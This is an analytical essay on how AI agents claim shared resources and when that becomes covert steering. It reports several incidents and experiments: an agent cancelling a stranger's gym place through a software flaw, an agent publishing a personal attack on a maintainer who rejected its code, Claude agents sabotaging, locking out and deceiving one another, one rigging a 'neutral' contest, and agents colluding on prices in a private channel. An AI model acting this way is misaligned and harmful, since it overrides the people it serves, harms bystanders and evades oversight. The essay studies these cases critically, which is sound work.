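Most office agents run on language models, but the agents in these experiments did not. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models. A model and a person each had a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On every turn, the model could move its own figure, give the person the turn and suggest a direction, or give up the turn without a suggestion. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

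Three of the models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+, solved almost every maze when they played alone. With a partner, they usually gave the first turn to whoever was closer to the exit. When the person was closer, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B gave up the first turn in 33 of 40 games and Command A+ in 31. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and did not do this. It took the first turn slightly more often when the person was closer than when the distances were equal.

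When both figures were equally far from the exit, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B took the first turn in all 40 games, and Command A+ did so in 39. This was reasonable because the team lost nothing by it and the person could see less of the maze. Whenever a model let the person go first, it also suggested a direction. The models made these suggestions openly and the person could ignore them, so this isn't evidence of covert steering.

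Only four people played, all four had co-written the paper, and the instructions called the partner a "teammate" without saying that it was human. Still, the result about ties matters for shared workspaces, where a person and an agent could often do a task equally well. If an agent takes every such task, each decision is defensible, but its colleagues end up with much less than half of the work they could have done. Mayer and colleagues' participants disliked this kind of imbalance, even in a three-minute game.

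### From the kitchen to the calendar

Office software already stores the kind of data that the cooking agent learned from. A calendar's history might show an assistant placing an early hold for a meeting that was later cancelled and, separately, an organiser choosing another day after finding an hour taken. Suppose a company trained an agent on such records and rewarded it whenever its principal got the time they wanted. The agent could learn that early holds make rivals choose other times, even if no assistant had ever used them for that purpose and the reward wasn't defined in terms of rivals. None of these experiments tested this, but the method would be the same.

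The benefits are less likely to carry over from the game to an office. The cooking partner who gave up on onions scored more, because the pair shared the extra points for tomato soup. Omar gets nothing from Mei's demo. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent can do harm by influencing people towards the wrong goal. Blocking the onions also breaks no promise, since they belong to nobody, whereas people in an office own calendars, have tickets assigned to them and may have been promised a machine.

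An agent in an office also gets much less feedback. The cooking agent could see its partner turn towards the tomatoes within seconds, while Mei's agent may never find out that Omar cancelled his review. This makes steering harder to learn from experience, but it also gives an agent that has learned it little sign of the harm.

Language models learn differently from the cooking agent. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them using people's ratings and practice on tasks, usually without recordings from one particular workplace. But a model may already know the tactic from books that explain how to gain an advantage by moving first. Practice could reinforce it if simulated colleagues back off whenever the model takes something. A model could also work out the tactic on the spot after reading in a chat that Omar wants the same hour. Its written reasoning might then mention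 Omar, which would give an investigator more evidence than the cooking agent's eight numbers, although what a model writes doesn't always reflect what determined its choice.

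## What have AI agents done when others needed the same resource?

When an agent gets something that other people needed, its reasons are usually hard to establish. Suppose Mei's agent has booked an hour that Omar wanted. It might have booked early because it expected him to give up once he saw the entry, which would be steering. It might have been overeager and booked time for a demo that Mei had only mentioned in passing. Or it might have deleted Omar's booking using a permission that nobody meant it to have, which would break the rules on access whatever it expected Omar to do.

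An agent's action counts as steering if it works only when someone reacts to it. Deleting Omar's booking isn't steering, because it frees the hour even if he never notices, but a booking meant to discourage him can work only if he sees it. Most of what agents did in four cases from 2026 was not steering. The clearest exception comes from an experiment by Anthropic, in which the agents steered one another.

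### Help in the team chat

Qadri and colleagues, who all work at Google, studied a workplace agent called Team Agent, which some of them had built. It spent five months in its teams' group chats and wrote over 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people, most of them software engineers, from 11 of the teams.

Team Agent mainly took up its colleagues' time and attention. One participant said it interrupted lively discussions to suggest meetings because it mistook additional points of view for disagreement. The people in the discussion were happy to continue in the chat. Someone also had to decline each unwanted meeting, even when neither person invited had wanted to meet.

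Other interruptions took longer to deal with. The agent often treated differences between versions of a document as errors and left comments about them. One morning, developers on one team found many notifications about these comments and had to stop their normal work to go through them. On another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports, apparently because it didn't understand that executives don't fix bugs.

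People who asked for help suffered the most serious loss. One participant described a "bystander effect" in which the agent reacted to a group thread and colleagues kept quiet because they assumed that someone was handling the problem. But, the participant said, "it's the agent and they're not helping me at all". The agent's reaction in effect claimed the request, so the person asking lost the attention of colleagues who might have helped.

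Participants also reported benefits, sometimes from the same kind of behaviour, and one called the agent a "lifesaver". Another appreciated it when Team Agent suggested a meeting after a long back-and-forth in a group chat. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent encouraged two people dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. One engineer had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, and it found that one, which the lead approved.

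A suggestion to meet can be welcome in one chat and a nuisance in another, and the number of messages isn't enough to tell which. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams start with an agent that can do little without being asked, then give it more freedom as it proves reliable. One participant complained of Team Agent that "it hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some people had already moved sensitive conversations to private chats without the agent, so its presence may have reduced how much the team discussed in the shared space.

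Teams could stop the agent from reading a message, document or bug report by adding the tag #NoAgent. The tag would have kept misleading reactions off a request for help, but only if the person asking had thought to add it beforehand. It would also have prevented the agent from giving a useful answer.

The interviews don't establish how often any of this happened. The researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and four of the 17 had used it for only a week. The study also has no count of how many requests went unanswered before and after the agent arrived.

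Team Agent's developers had told it to be friendly, which is enough to explain why it reacted to threads. There is no sign that it did so to keep people out of them. The agent was overeager, partly because its developers had built it to take the initiative.

### A task for beginners

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, found a small change that might make it faster. He measured the gain, described the solution and posted the task with the label "good first issue", which marks work for newcomers. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took longer than making the change himself would have. He wanted to give a beginner some real but low-risk work, with experienced people on hand to help.

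In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which appeared to run on OpenClaw, software for setting up one's own agents, opened a pull request containing a finished change. The pull request claimed the task only by convention, since others could still submit their own solutions. But a beginner who saw a finished solution would probably have looked for something else to do.

*First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes the agent's work before any dispute began. The agent first wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. The project's automatic checks failed almost immediately because the replacement didn't work for every kind of data. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files. It planned to wait for a review and look for more "good first issue" tasks "to build experience with open-source workflows".

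The agent seems to have taken the label as an invitation, as a human beginner would. Its post doesn't mention anyone else who might want the task, so this looks like eagerness rather than an attempt to keep people away. Even so, its plan to find more such tasks could have harmed the project. An agent could finish a whole list of tasks in an afternoon, even if each might take a beginner a week, and leave newcomers nothing to start with.

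According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, Shambaugh then closed the pull request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

The maintainers refused the code for two reasons. Their policy requires human involvement in new contributions because volunteers have limited time for reviews. They had also reserved this task for teaching, which Shambaugh considered wasted on "ephemeral AI agents". The agent had listed four lessons from the exercise, but the maintainers were hoping to bring a person into their community.

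The agent treated the refusal as an injustice. The blogger DeepakNess quotes its complaint that its 36% speed improvement was unwelcome, while Shambaugh's 25% was fine. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), accused Shambaugh of protecting his ego and listed the agent's next steps, which were to "monitor if Scott responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the project's other maintainers, and record future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

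About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post without reading his. The agent later backed down, and in a post that DeepakNess quotes, it apologised and promised to do better at reading projects' policies before contributing.

The agent's plan to monitor Shambaugh's response shows that the attack was meant to influence him. But the agent attacked him publicly after its claim had failed, hoping to get the code accepted. Steering works through the claim itself, and nothing suggests that the agent opened the pull request to change what anyone else did.

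It's also uncertain how much of this the agent did alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and says that much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from people. Shambaugh considered whether a person had told the agent to write the attack or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or whether the agent's personality file had been enough. OpenClaw's default file encourages agents to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking, and an agent can rewrite its own file. The operator later came forward, but an operator has an obvious interest in saying that the agent acted alone.

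The loss to beginners was probably small, because closing the pull request made the task available again. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth adding. They wouldn't have merged a beginner's code either, though the beginner would still have learned something. Shambaugh lost more. He lost the time he had put into the task and some of his reputation among people who read only the agent's version.

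### A place on the waiting list

Shambaugh could undo the agent's claim by closing the pull request. In Australia, an agent removed a gym member from a waiting list, and the member had no way to undo it, even though the person the agent was acting for wanted to put them back.

ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about it the next day. According to ASD (2026), the agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and also removed another customer from a waiting list.

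Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes a man named Andrew who asked his OpenClaw agent, which reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way around the gym's limits and booked classes months in advance. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* puts it at several weeks beyond the limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent reported that it had "tested" a cancellation on the person in first place and that it had worked, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to undo this, and it answered that it couldn't add the person back.

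Only the early bookings were preemption. If members may book a class a week ahead, for example, someone who logs in at the first permitted minute will find that Andrew already has a place. Other members could not have beaten him by being quick, because the software would have refused their earlier bookings. They would also have had no reason to suspect anything, since popular classes often fill up fast. Andrew could at least give those places back by cancelling.

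Removing the first person from the waiting list interrupted a claim they had already made, which is closer to preemption in the computing sense. That person lost their chance at the next free spot. The removal did very little for Andrew, who moved up one place and still had two people ahead of him.

The booking software reportedly did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it, so anyone who knew how to send the request could cancel a stranger's place. The agent tried this on a real customer without first making sure that it could reverse the cancellation. It then failed to restore the customer's place and blamed the software's authorisation rules.

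This was both overeager help and a violation of access rules. Andrew had asked whether the agent could move him up, which could be read as a question or a request. The agent could have treated it as a question and told him about the flaw without using it. Even as a request, his words didn't give the agent any right to cancel someone else's place, and neither did the missing check. ASD classifies the behaviour as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user intended.

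The cancellation moved Andrew up whether or not the removed member noticed, and the agent told Andrew exactly what it had done, so this wasn't steering. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes Andrew's blog: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful."

Some commentators describe such cases in terms too broad to separate harmful acts from useful ones. According to PBS, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions didn't spell out. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the gym case with dozens of AI breaches in which people set the objective and agents improvised the means. An agent that finds Mei a room with a projector because she mentioned slides is also improvising. The gym agent was at fault because it used a power over other people's bookings that neither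 Andrew nor the gym had given it.

The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from Andrew and his messages with the agent. Many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. He later deleted his blog post and declined an interview with the BBC. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment.

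Nobody has established which version of Claude the agent used. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse to do this. The case therefore can't show how likely a current agent is to behave this way, though the weakness in the booking software would have been a problem with any agent or a dishonest customer.

### Three agents, one codebase

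Anthropic had better evidence of motives in its own experiment, because the researchers could read what the models wrote while deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that the researchers set up after seeing something similar in real use. They told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a Python program that ran on a shared machine, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed.

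The three orders were incompatible because the program could end up in only one language. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time, and sorted the results into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by withdrawal if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

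Every model quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing its work on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another by blocking access to the machine, stopping rival programs and disguising their own work so that the others would leave it alone. The disguises were deliberate attempts to deceive the other agents, while the lockouts relied on force and would have worked however the others responded.

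How the conflict ended varied widely by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Some runs ended when agents withdrew because they were unwilling to escalate further. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

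The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed its actions, and Anthropic counted these runs as truces. Anthropic also notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. A more capable agent can take a resource from its rivals faster, whether or not it later gives it back.

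Truces usually began when an agent worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. The agents then left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Asking for a person was probably the most useful thing they could do, because only the people who had given the orders could say which language they needed.

At least one agent recognized that force could do harm before using it. An instance of Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and wrote that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. An agent in an office could face the same choice over a shared document, and a person there would see that the file was locked but not the agent's reasoning.

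The experiment doesn't show how often agents will fight in ordinary workplaces. The researchers made the orders impossible to reconcile, and three copies of one model probably behave more alike than agents from different companies would. But two managers can easily give their agents conflicting orders by accident, particularly if each assumes nobody else is working on the program.

### A contest with a likely winner

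In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use. They would convert the program to each language, measure each version's performance, and keep the best one. This sounds fair, and it produces a working program instead of a conflict.

The agent told to use Rust had another reason to like the idea of a contest. Rust is known for producing fast programs, and the agent wrote in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measurements that would favour Rust while seeming neutral to the other agents. It also warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted the contest, lost, and handed the program over to the Rust agent, abandoning their users' instructions.

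This case is the best evidence of steering among the four. The proposal could succeed only if the other agents agreed, and the Rust agent chose its wording with their reactions in mind. The agent also tried to hide part of its purpose, which matters for deciding when influence is covert. Unlike the cooking agent that learned to leave plates near its partner, this agent put its strategy into words.

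There are reasons not to read too much into this. The other two agents were copies of the same model, so they presumably also knew that Rust is fast. They may have recognized that the proposal favored Rust and accepted it anyway, because any agreed result was better than four hours of sabotage. Speed is also a sensible thing to want from a program, so the contest wasn't a sham.

The users may not have wanted speed. Suppose Omar had asked for Go because everyone on his team can read it. A test of speed would ignore that reason, and a test of how quickly his colleagues could fix a fault might have picked a different winner. Whoever chooses the measurement may well determine the result, even if everyone measures honestly.

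The contest also bound people who had no part in it. If Mei's agent had proposed it and Omar's agent had lost, Omar might have come back to find that he had lost the program because Mei's agent had persuaded his own to drop his request. The agents could have left the decision with Mei and Omar by calling a truce, pausing the work and asking them, though this would have taken longer.

### Keeping files apart

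Agents can also avoid conflict by dividing up the work so thoroughly that they hardly interact. Anthropic observed this when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game. Each group had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared code repository. The researchers tried three sets of instructions, including one that put a single agent in charge, but this made little difference, and all the games were bad.

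Agents using older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents using Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name, and in another experiment agents flooded a shared job queue.

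Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their pull requests, but mainly by working on files they didn't share with other agents. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For the files an agent has worked on, the score averages the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote more of the code. An agent that works only on unshared files scores zero. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

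The median agent using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview had a low score. Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, was the only one whose agents shared files to a considerable extent and still completed most of their pull requests. Agents can therefore avoid conflict without keeping to separate files.

Separation is often a good idea, and it works well when nobody depends on anyone else's part. These agents may simply have divided the work as human programmers do. In another test, Anthropic let 45 agents choose where to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that independently searched assigned sections found 21. The group used about four times as much computation and searched more widely, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the core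 code. Still, only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group found many that the assigned searches missed.

A game is harder to divide, because a change to the map may require a change to the combat system. If each file effectively has one owner, anyone who needs a change in that file has to persuade the owner or work around it. The agents hadn't locked these files, and the experiment had no human programmers who might have wanted to edit them. A person who joined such a project could change any file, but might leave an agent's file alone, just as people pass over a ticket assigned to someone else.

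## Is first come, first served fair when some claimants are AI agents?

Most shared workspaces give a free room, an open ticket or an idle machine to whoever claims it first. People rarely object, although this rule ignores how much each person needs what they claim. It seems fair partly because the people competing are about equally fast, so each wins sometimes. They are no longer equally fast when one of them has an agent that checks the calendar every minute.

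### Why people accept the rule

First come, first served is easy to apply. To decide who gets a room, the software only has to compare two times, while a manager would have to hear both sides. Property law has long relied on the same idea. Rose (1994), in *Property and Persuasion*, discusses a New York case from 1805 in which a hunter named Post was chasing a fox when another man, Pierson, killed it and carried it off. The court gave the fox to Pierson. Everyone understands killing an animal as a claim to it, and the judges thought a clear rule would prevent quarrels among hunters.

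One judge in Pierson v. Post disagreed, arguing that few people would keep hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end of the chase. If an agent claims an unassigned ticket that a developer has been working on without telling anyone, the developer is in the same position as Post, the hunter who lost the fox.

Rose argues that a claim works only if other people can read it, so the law favours those who use the signs it recognises. In an 1823 case about land in Illinois and Indiana, one side argued that Native American tribes had never owned the land because they had not done enough to mark it as theirs. The court decided the case on other grounds. In a shared workspace, the signs that count are bookings, assignments and locks. Agents can make these all day, while people often plan to use something without recording it.

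First come, first served also prevents fights. The biologist John Maynard Smith used game theory to explain why animals often leave a territory to whoever occupied it first. Suppose two colleagues want an hour worth 10 to either of them, and losing a fight over it costs 30. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, which averages −10. Suppose also that everyone in the office fights for an hour they claimed first and otherwise gives way. Someone who is first half the time gets 5 on average. A person who fought over every hour would get 10 when first and −10 when second, for an average of 0. A person who never fought would also get less than 5, because they would lose some hours they had claimed first. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, so it is stable. *Competing for Resources*, by De Mulatier, Pinneri and colleagues, also attributes the rule's stability to avoiding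 the costs of fighting.

A stable rule can still be unfair. In this game, a rule that the latecomer always wins would be as stable as first come, first served. Omar gives way even if he is never first, because he gets 0 by giving way and −10 by fighting. If Mei's agent books every hour they both want, the office stays peaceful and Omar gets none of those hours. A lack of quarrels is therefore weak evidence that people are getting a fair share.

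Haddock raises a related objection in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*. Any rule that ranks people on a single scale will usually identify one clear owner, which supporters of first come, first served see as an advantage of their rule. Alphabetical order, for example, would settle who gets a room just as quickly.

First come, first served seems to have one advantage over alphabetical order, which is equal opportunity. According to *Original Assignment of Private Property*, people often consider it egalitarian because everyone has the same chance at the start, whatever their class, race or religion. That argument fails if some people have much faster agents than others. Arriving early also used to take some effort, so it was a rough sign of how much a person wanted something. An agent can watch a thousand rooms at once, so being first reveals much less about what its principal needs.

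### Racing for a slot worth 10

Suppose Mei and Omar both want a slot worth 10, and neither has an agent. Whoever puts more effort into watching for it gets it, and the loser's effort is wasted. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries worked out the equilibria of such contests in *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information*. Economists also use these auctions to model research races and competition for promotion.

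Let effort be measured in the same units as the slot. Neither person can settle on a fixed amount. If Omar always spent 4, Mei could spend slightly more and win every time, and he would then do better to change. In equilibrium, both pick an amount at random, with everything from 0 to 10 equally likely. When Omar does this, an effort of x wins Mei the slot with probability x/10, so her expected gain is

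10 × x/10 − x = 0

whatever she chooses. Each spends 5 on average. Together they spend 10 to win a slot worth 10, so they are no better off than if the slot did not exist.

Now suppose Mei has an agent that spends a hundredth of what Omar does for the same amount of watching. Omar would have to spend 10 to match the agent's 0.1. The same model predicts that average wasted spending falls from 10 to about 0.1, but that Omar stays out of the race 99% of the time and wins only one slot in 200.

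Omar's average gain after effort is still zero, as it was in the equal race, while Mei's has risen to 9.9. By that measure he is no worse off, but he used to get half the slots and now gets almost none. If his project needs those meetings, the time he saves by no longer trying to book them does little to make up for losing them.

He could get the same agent, since a company can give it to everyone in an afternoon. Effort would then cost each of them a hundredth as much, but they would still have to outdo each other, so they would put in a hundred times as much effort and again spend 10 between them. Lueck and Miceli describe the same pattern in *Property Law*, for claims to land and other unowned property. Differences between rivals reduce the waste, but it returns if the others can acquire the winner's technology.

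Rivals can also waste value by claiming things too early. In Lueck and Miceli's model, land earns a rent that grows at a rate g, the interest rate is r, and claiming the land has a one-off cost. A lone settler waits until the rent covers the interest on that cost. Competing settlers each try to get there just before the others, until the whole gain is gone. The race brings the claim forward by

ln(r / (r − g)) / g

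years. With interest at 10% and rent growing by 5% a year, they claim the land about 14 years too soon. A team that books rooms for all of next year, before it knows which meetings it will hold, is making a similar mistake.

Historians and economists disagree about how much waste such races caused. Lueck and Miceli cite some studies that criticise first possession for wasteful races over homestead land and water, and others that found little waste in homesteading, mining and patents. Lueck (1995) suggests in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* that the waste might be small because the law tends to grant possession at the point when claimants differ most. An office can do this too, by assigning a fault to the developer who wrote the code before anyone else looks at the fault. This works well because that developer is probably the best person to fix it. An agent can also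 end the race by booking quickly, but its speed has no bearing on whose meeting matters more.

### Norms that people already follow

People soften the rule of first come, first served with manners. Rose mentions asking a neighbour in a cinema queue to save one's place, and the Chicago custom of shovelling snow out of a parking space and leaving a chair there. The law doesn't recognise either claim as property, but other people respect both because they think they are reasonable.

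Office workers also preemptively block out hours on their own calendars so that colleagues can't fill them with meetings, a habit Leysia Palen described in a 1999 study of shared calendars. If agents start scheduling more meetings, people will probably block out more time, and their calendars will make them look busier than they are. Agents that search for free time will then find less of it and have more reason to book early.

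People resent a claim that its holder doesn't use. Software developers call it "cookie licking" when someone takes a task and leaves it idle, like a child who licks a biscuit so that nobody else will eat it. Lueck and Miceli describe "use-it-or-lose-it" rules for minerals, trademarks and water, though the law allows short absences. In an 1871 case, a farmer piled up manure from a roadside ditch and went home to fetch a cart. Another man began taking the manure away, but the court ruled that it still belonged to the farmer. The main penalty for leaving a task idle is colleagues' disapproval, which an agent won't feel, though its principal might if the claim carried the principal's name.

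Co-authors often treat parts of a shared document as their own. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) had 30 people in 14 teams spend a week using an editor in which they could create and share AI agents. Anyone could edit the profile that defined an agent, but participants saw it as the personal territory of whoever wrote it. They treated the agent and its output as shared. They also fitted agents into their existing habits instead of accepting them as team members, so they may not respect an agent's claim as they would a colleague's.

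That study can't show how people react when an agent rewrites their paragraph, because its agents could only add comments. Lehmann and colleagues set this limit after earlier research found that co-authors can take an edit as criticism.

### What agents do in a queue

In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only limited traffic. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, which is more than 20,000 requests per job. A colleague submitting a job by hand would have been competing with all those requests.

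This looks like the race between equals, except that the agents send requests instead of spending hours watching. Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of similar agents to make the same choices. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies.

Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing. This could stop the flood of claims, but in another Anthropic experiment, agents competing to sell the same goods used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with a forum might likewise divide the machines among themselves, leaving out any colleague who doesn't have an agent there.

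Replying quickly can also give an agent an advantage where nobody has adopted first come, first served. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought meals or contractors' services for customers and others sold them for businesses. The buyers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case they report, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage. They warn that businesses could gain more from answering quickly than from offering something better.

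These were 2025 models, and taking the first acceptable offer is sensible if the later ones are no better. But the result matters for managers who delegate decisions. If Priya asked an agent to give a room to the most important meeting, it might pick the first plausible request. She could guard against this by making it wait for all the requests and then shuffling them.

### One agent for each person, or one for all

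*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. One test used a first come, first served queue for merging code changes into a shared project before a release. Four users each wanted a change merged. In the hardest version, the changes together needed 130 minutes on the only testing machine, and the deadline was 105 minutes away. One change fixed a security hole, and another corrected examples for a tutorial due later that month. The agents had instructions to merge the most valuable set of changes and let the least critical one wait.

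Even when they could message one another, separate agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 65% of the best possible value, and those running Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 55%. The coordinator achieved 79% with either model. Arrival order was a poor guide to which change was more valuable. Across all three versions of the test, separate agents merged the more valuable of two changes first 19% to 49% of the time, while the coordinator did so 97% to 100% of the time.

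The gap was larger when 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew, more of the agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

GPT and Qwen agents ignored other users' claims, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Respecting every existing claim can therefore lower a group's score, although someone whose job was stopped without consent would still have good reason to complain.

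No people competed with the agents in these tests, and the researchers decided what each job was worth. The coordinator could also see everyone's requests from the start, whereas separate agents had to learn them from one another. In an office, a coordinator would need the same access, and its users would have to trust it not to favour anyone.

### Other ways to share

First come, first served does little harm when resources are plentiful. De Mulatier and colleagues simulated agents that learned to compete for resources that only one agent could use at a time. All the agents earned the same on average when there was no crowding, but with crowding, some lucky ones became established owners of a medium-value resource and earned more than the rest. An office that always has ten empty rooms can keep the rule, and the alternatives are worth the trouble mainly for things that often run out.

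With **batching**, the software collects requests until a set time and then decides among them, so the order of requests within a batch doesn't matter. The batch has to stay open long enough for the slowest people it is meant to protect. Omar planned to look for a time after lunch, so a batch that closed at noon would not help him, but one that closed at five would. Batching also delays decisions. If requests arrive evenly over a 24-hour batch, people wait 12 hours on average. The software still needs a second rule to choose the winner.

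A lottery is quick and gives a slow person the same chance as a fast one, but it ignores need. In the earlier example, the group got a total of 6 if Omar's review had the only free hour and 1 if Mei's movable demo took it. A lottery would give 3.5 on average, which is better than letting the faster agent win but much worse than asking what the meetings are for. A lottery also gives people a reason to enter repeatedly. If Mei's agents submit nine requests and Omar submits one, she has a 90% chance of winning, so each person should get one entry however many agents they have.

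Randomness can also stop similar agents from all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this in groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6 jobs when the agents received no random number, 5.12 when they all received the same one, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini groups improved from 5.04 with no number to 7.25 with different numbers. A random number helps only if the agent uses it, and a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

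A quota on how much each person can claim prevents one agent from taking everything and still lets people book instantly within their share, but it can leave capacity unused. Suppose five people share ten hours on a machine, with two hours each. If four of them need one hour each this week and Omar needs six, he gets two and the machine is idle for four. The office could release unused hours near the end of the week, though the fastest agent would probably get them.

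Paliskara and colleagues' results give the best evidence for **priority by need**. In the hardest merging test, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of importance raised their score from 65% to 97%. Sonnet 5 agents rose only from 55% to 67%, but reached 95% when the instructions also told the owner of the last change to stand down. With that extra instruction, Opus 5 agents scored 83%, lower than with the order alone. Each figure comes from only four or five runs, so the differences between instructions may not be reliable.

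In another of their tests, patients' agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone with a routine appointment to another time. When Opus 5 agents failed an urgent patient, they had mostly booked a later day instead of moving anyone. The researchers then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A run counted as a success only if the displaced patient also got a new appointment, and any office could adopt the same condition.

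Ranking claimants by need takes time, and people exaggerate their needs. Agents make this worse because they can write a persuasive case for any meeting in seconds. People whose work always ranks low may also never get a turn. An auction would make exaggeration expensive, but Lueck and Miceli point out that someone has to design and run it, and that interest groups try to bend its rules. That would usually be too much trouble for a meeting room.

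An office can reserve some rooms, hours or tasks for people to claim themselves, as Matplotlib's maintainers did with their task for beginners. This protects people from faster agents without making anyone rank their needs. Whatever people leave unclaimed will go unused unless agents can take it shortly beforehand. The rule is also hard to enforce when an agent books through the account of the person it works for, because the system records only that person's name. It can be unfair to people who rely on an agent because they have a disability or work while their colleagues are asleep. They may need an exemption or a colleague to book for them.

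## When is claiming first covert influence?

Quotas, lotteries and queues treat a request the same way whatever the reason for it, but the reason would matter to Omar. He was unlucky if Mei's agent took Thursday at 10:00 because her demo could happen at no other time, but he has grounds for complaint if it took the hour so that nobody would review her plan, and more so if he never finds out why. *Covert influence* is steering someone who doesn't know that they are being steered, or doesn't know the purpose.

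### Hidden influence in plain sight

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work later. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out late, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff understand what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them, but they still understand their situation. If she only pretends she can fire them, she manipulates them, because they misunderstand their choice.

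A booking that everyone can see may still be hidden influence if people are wrong about its purpose. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had asked whether a government must also explain the psychology behind the warnings to avoid hiding anything. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them, hoping that smokers would start drinking instead, the influence would be hidden, because people would be wrong about the purpose of the warnings even though they could still see them.

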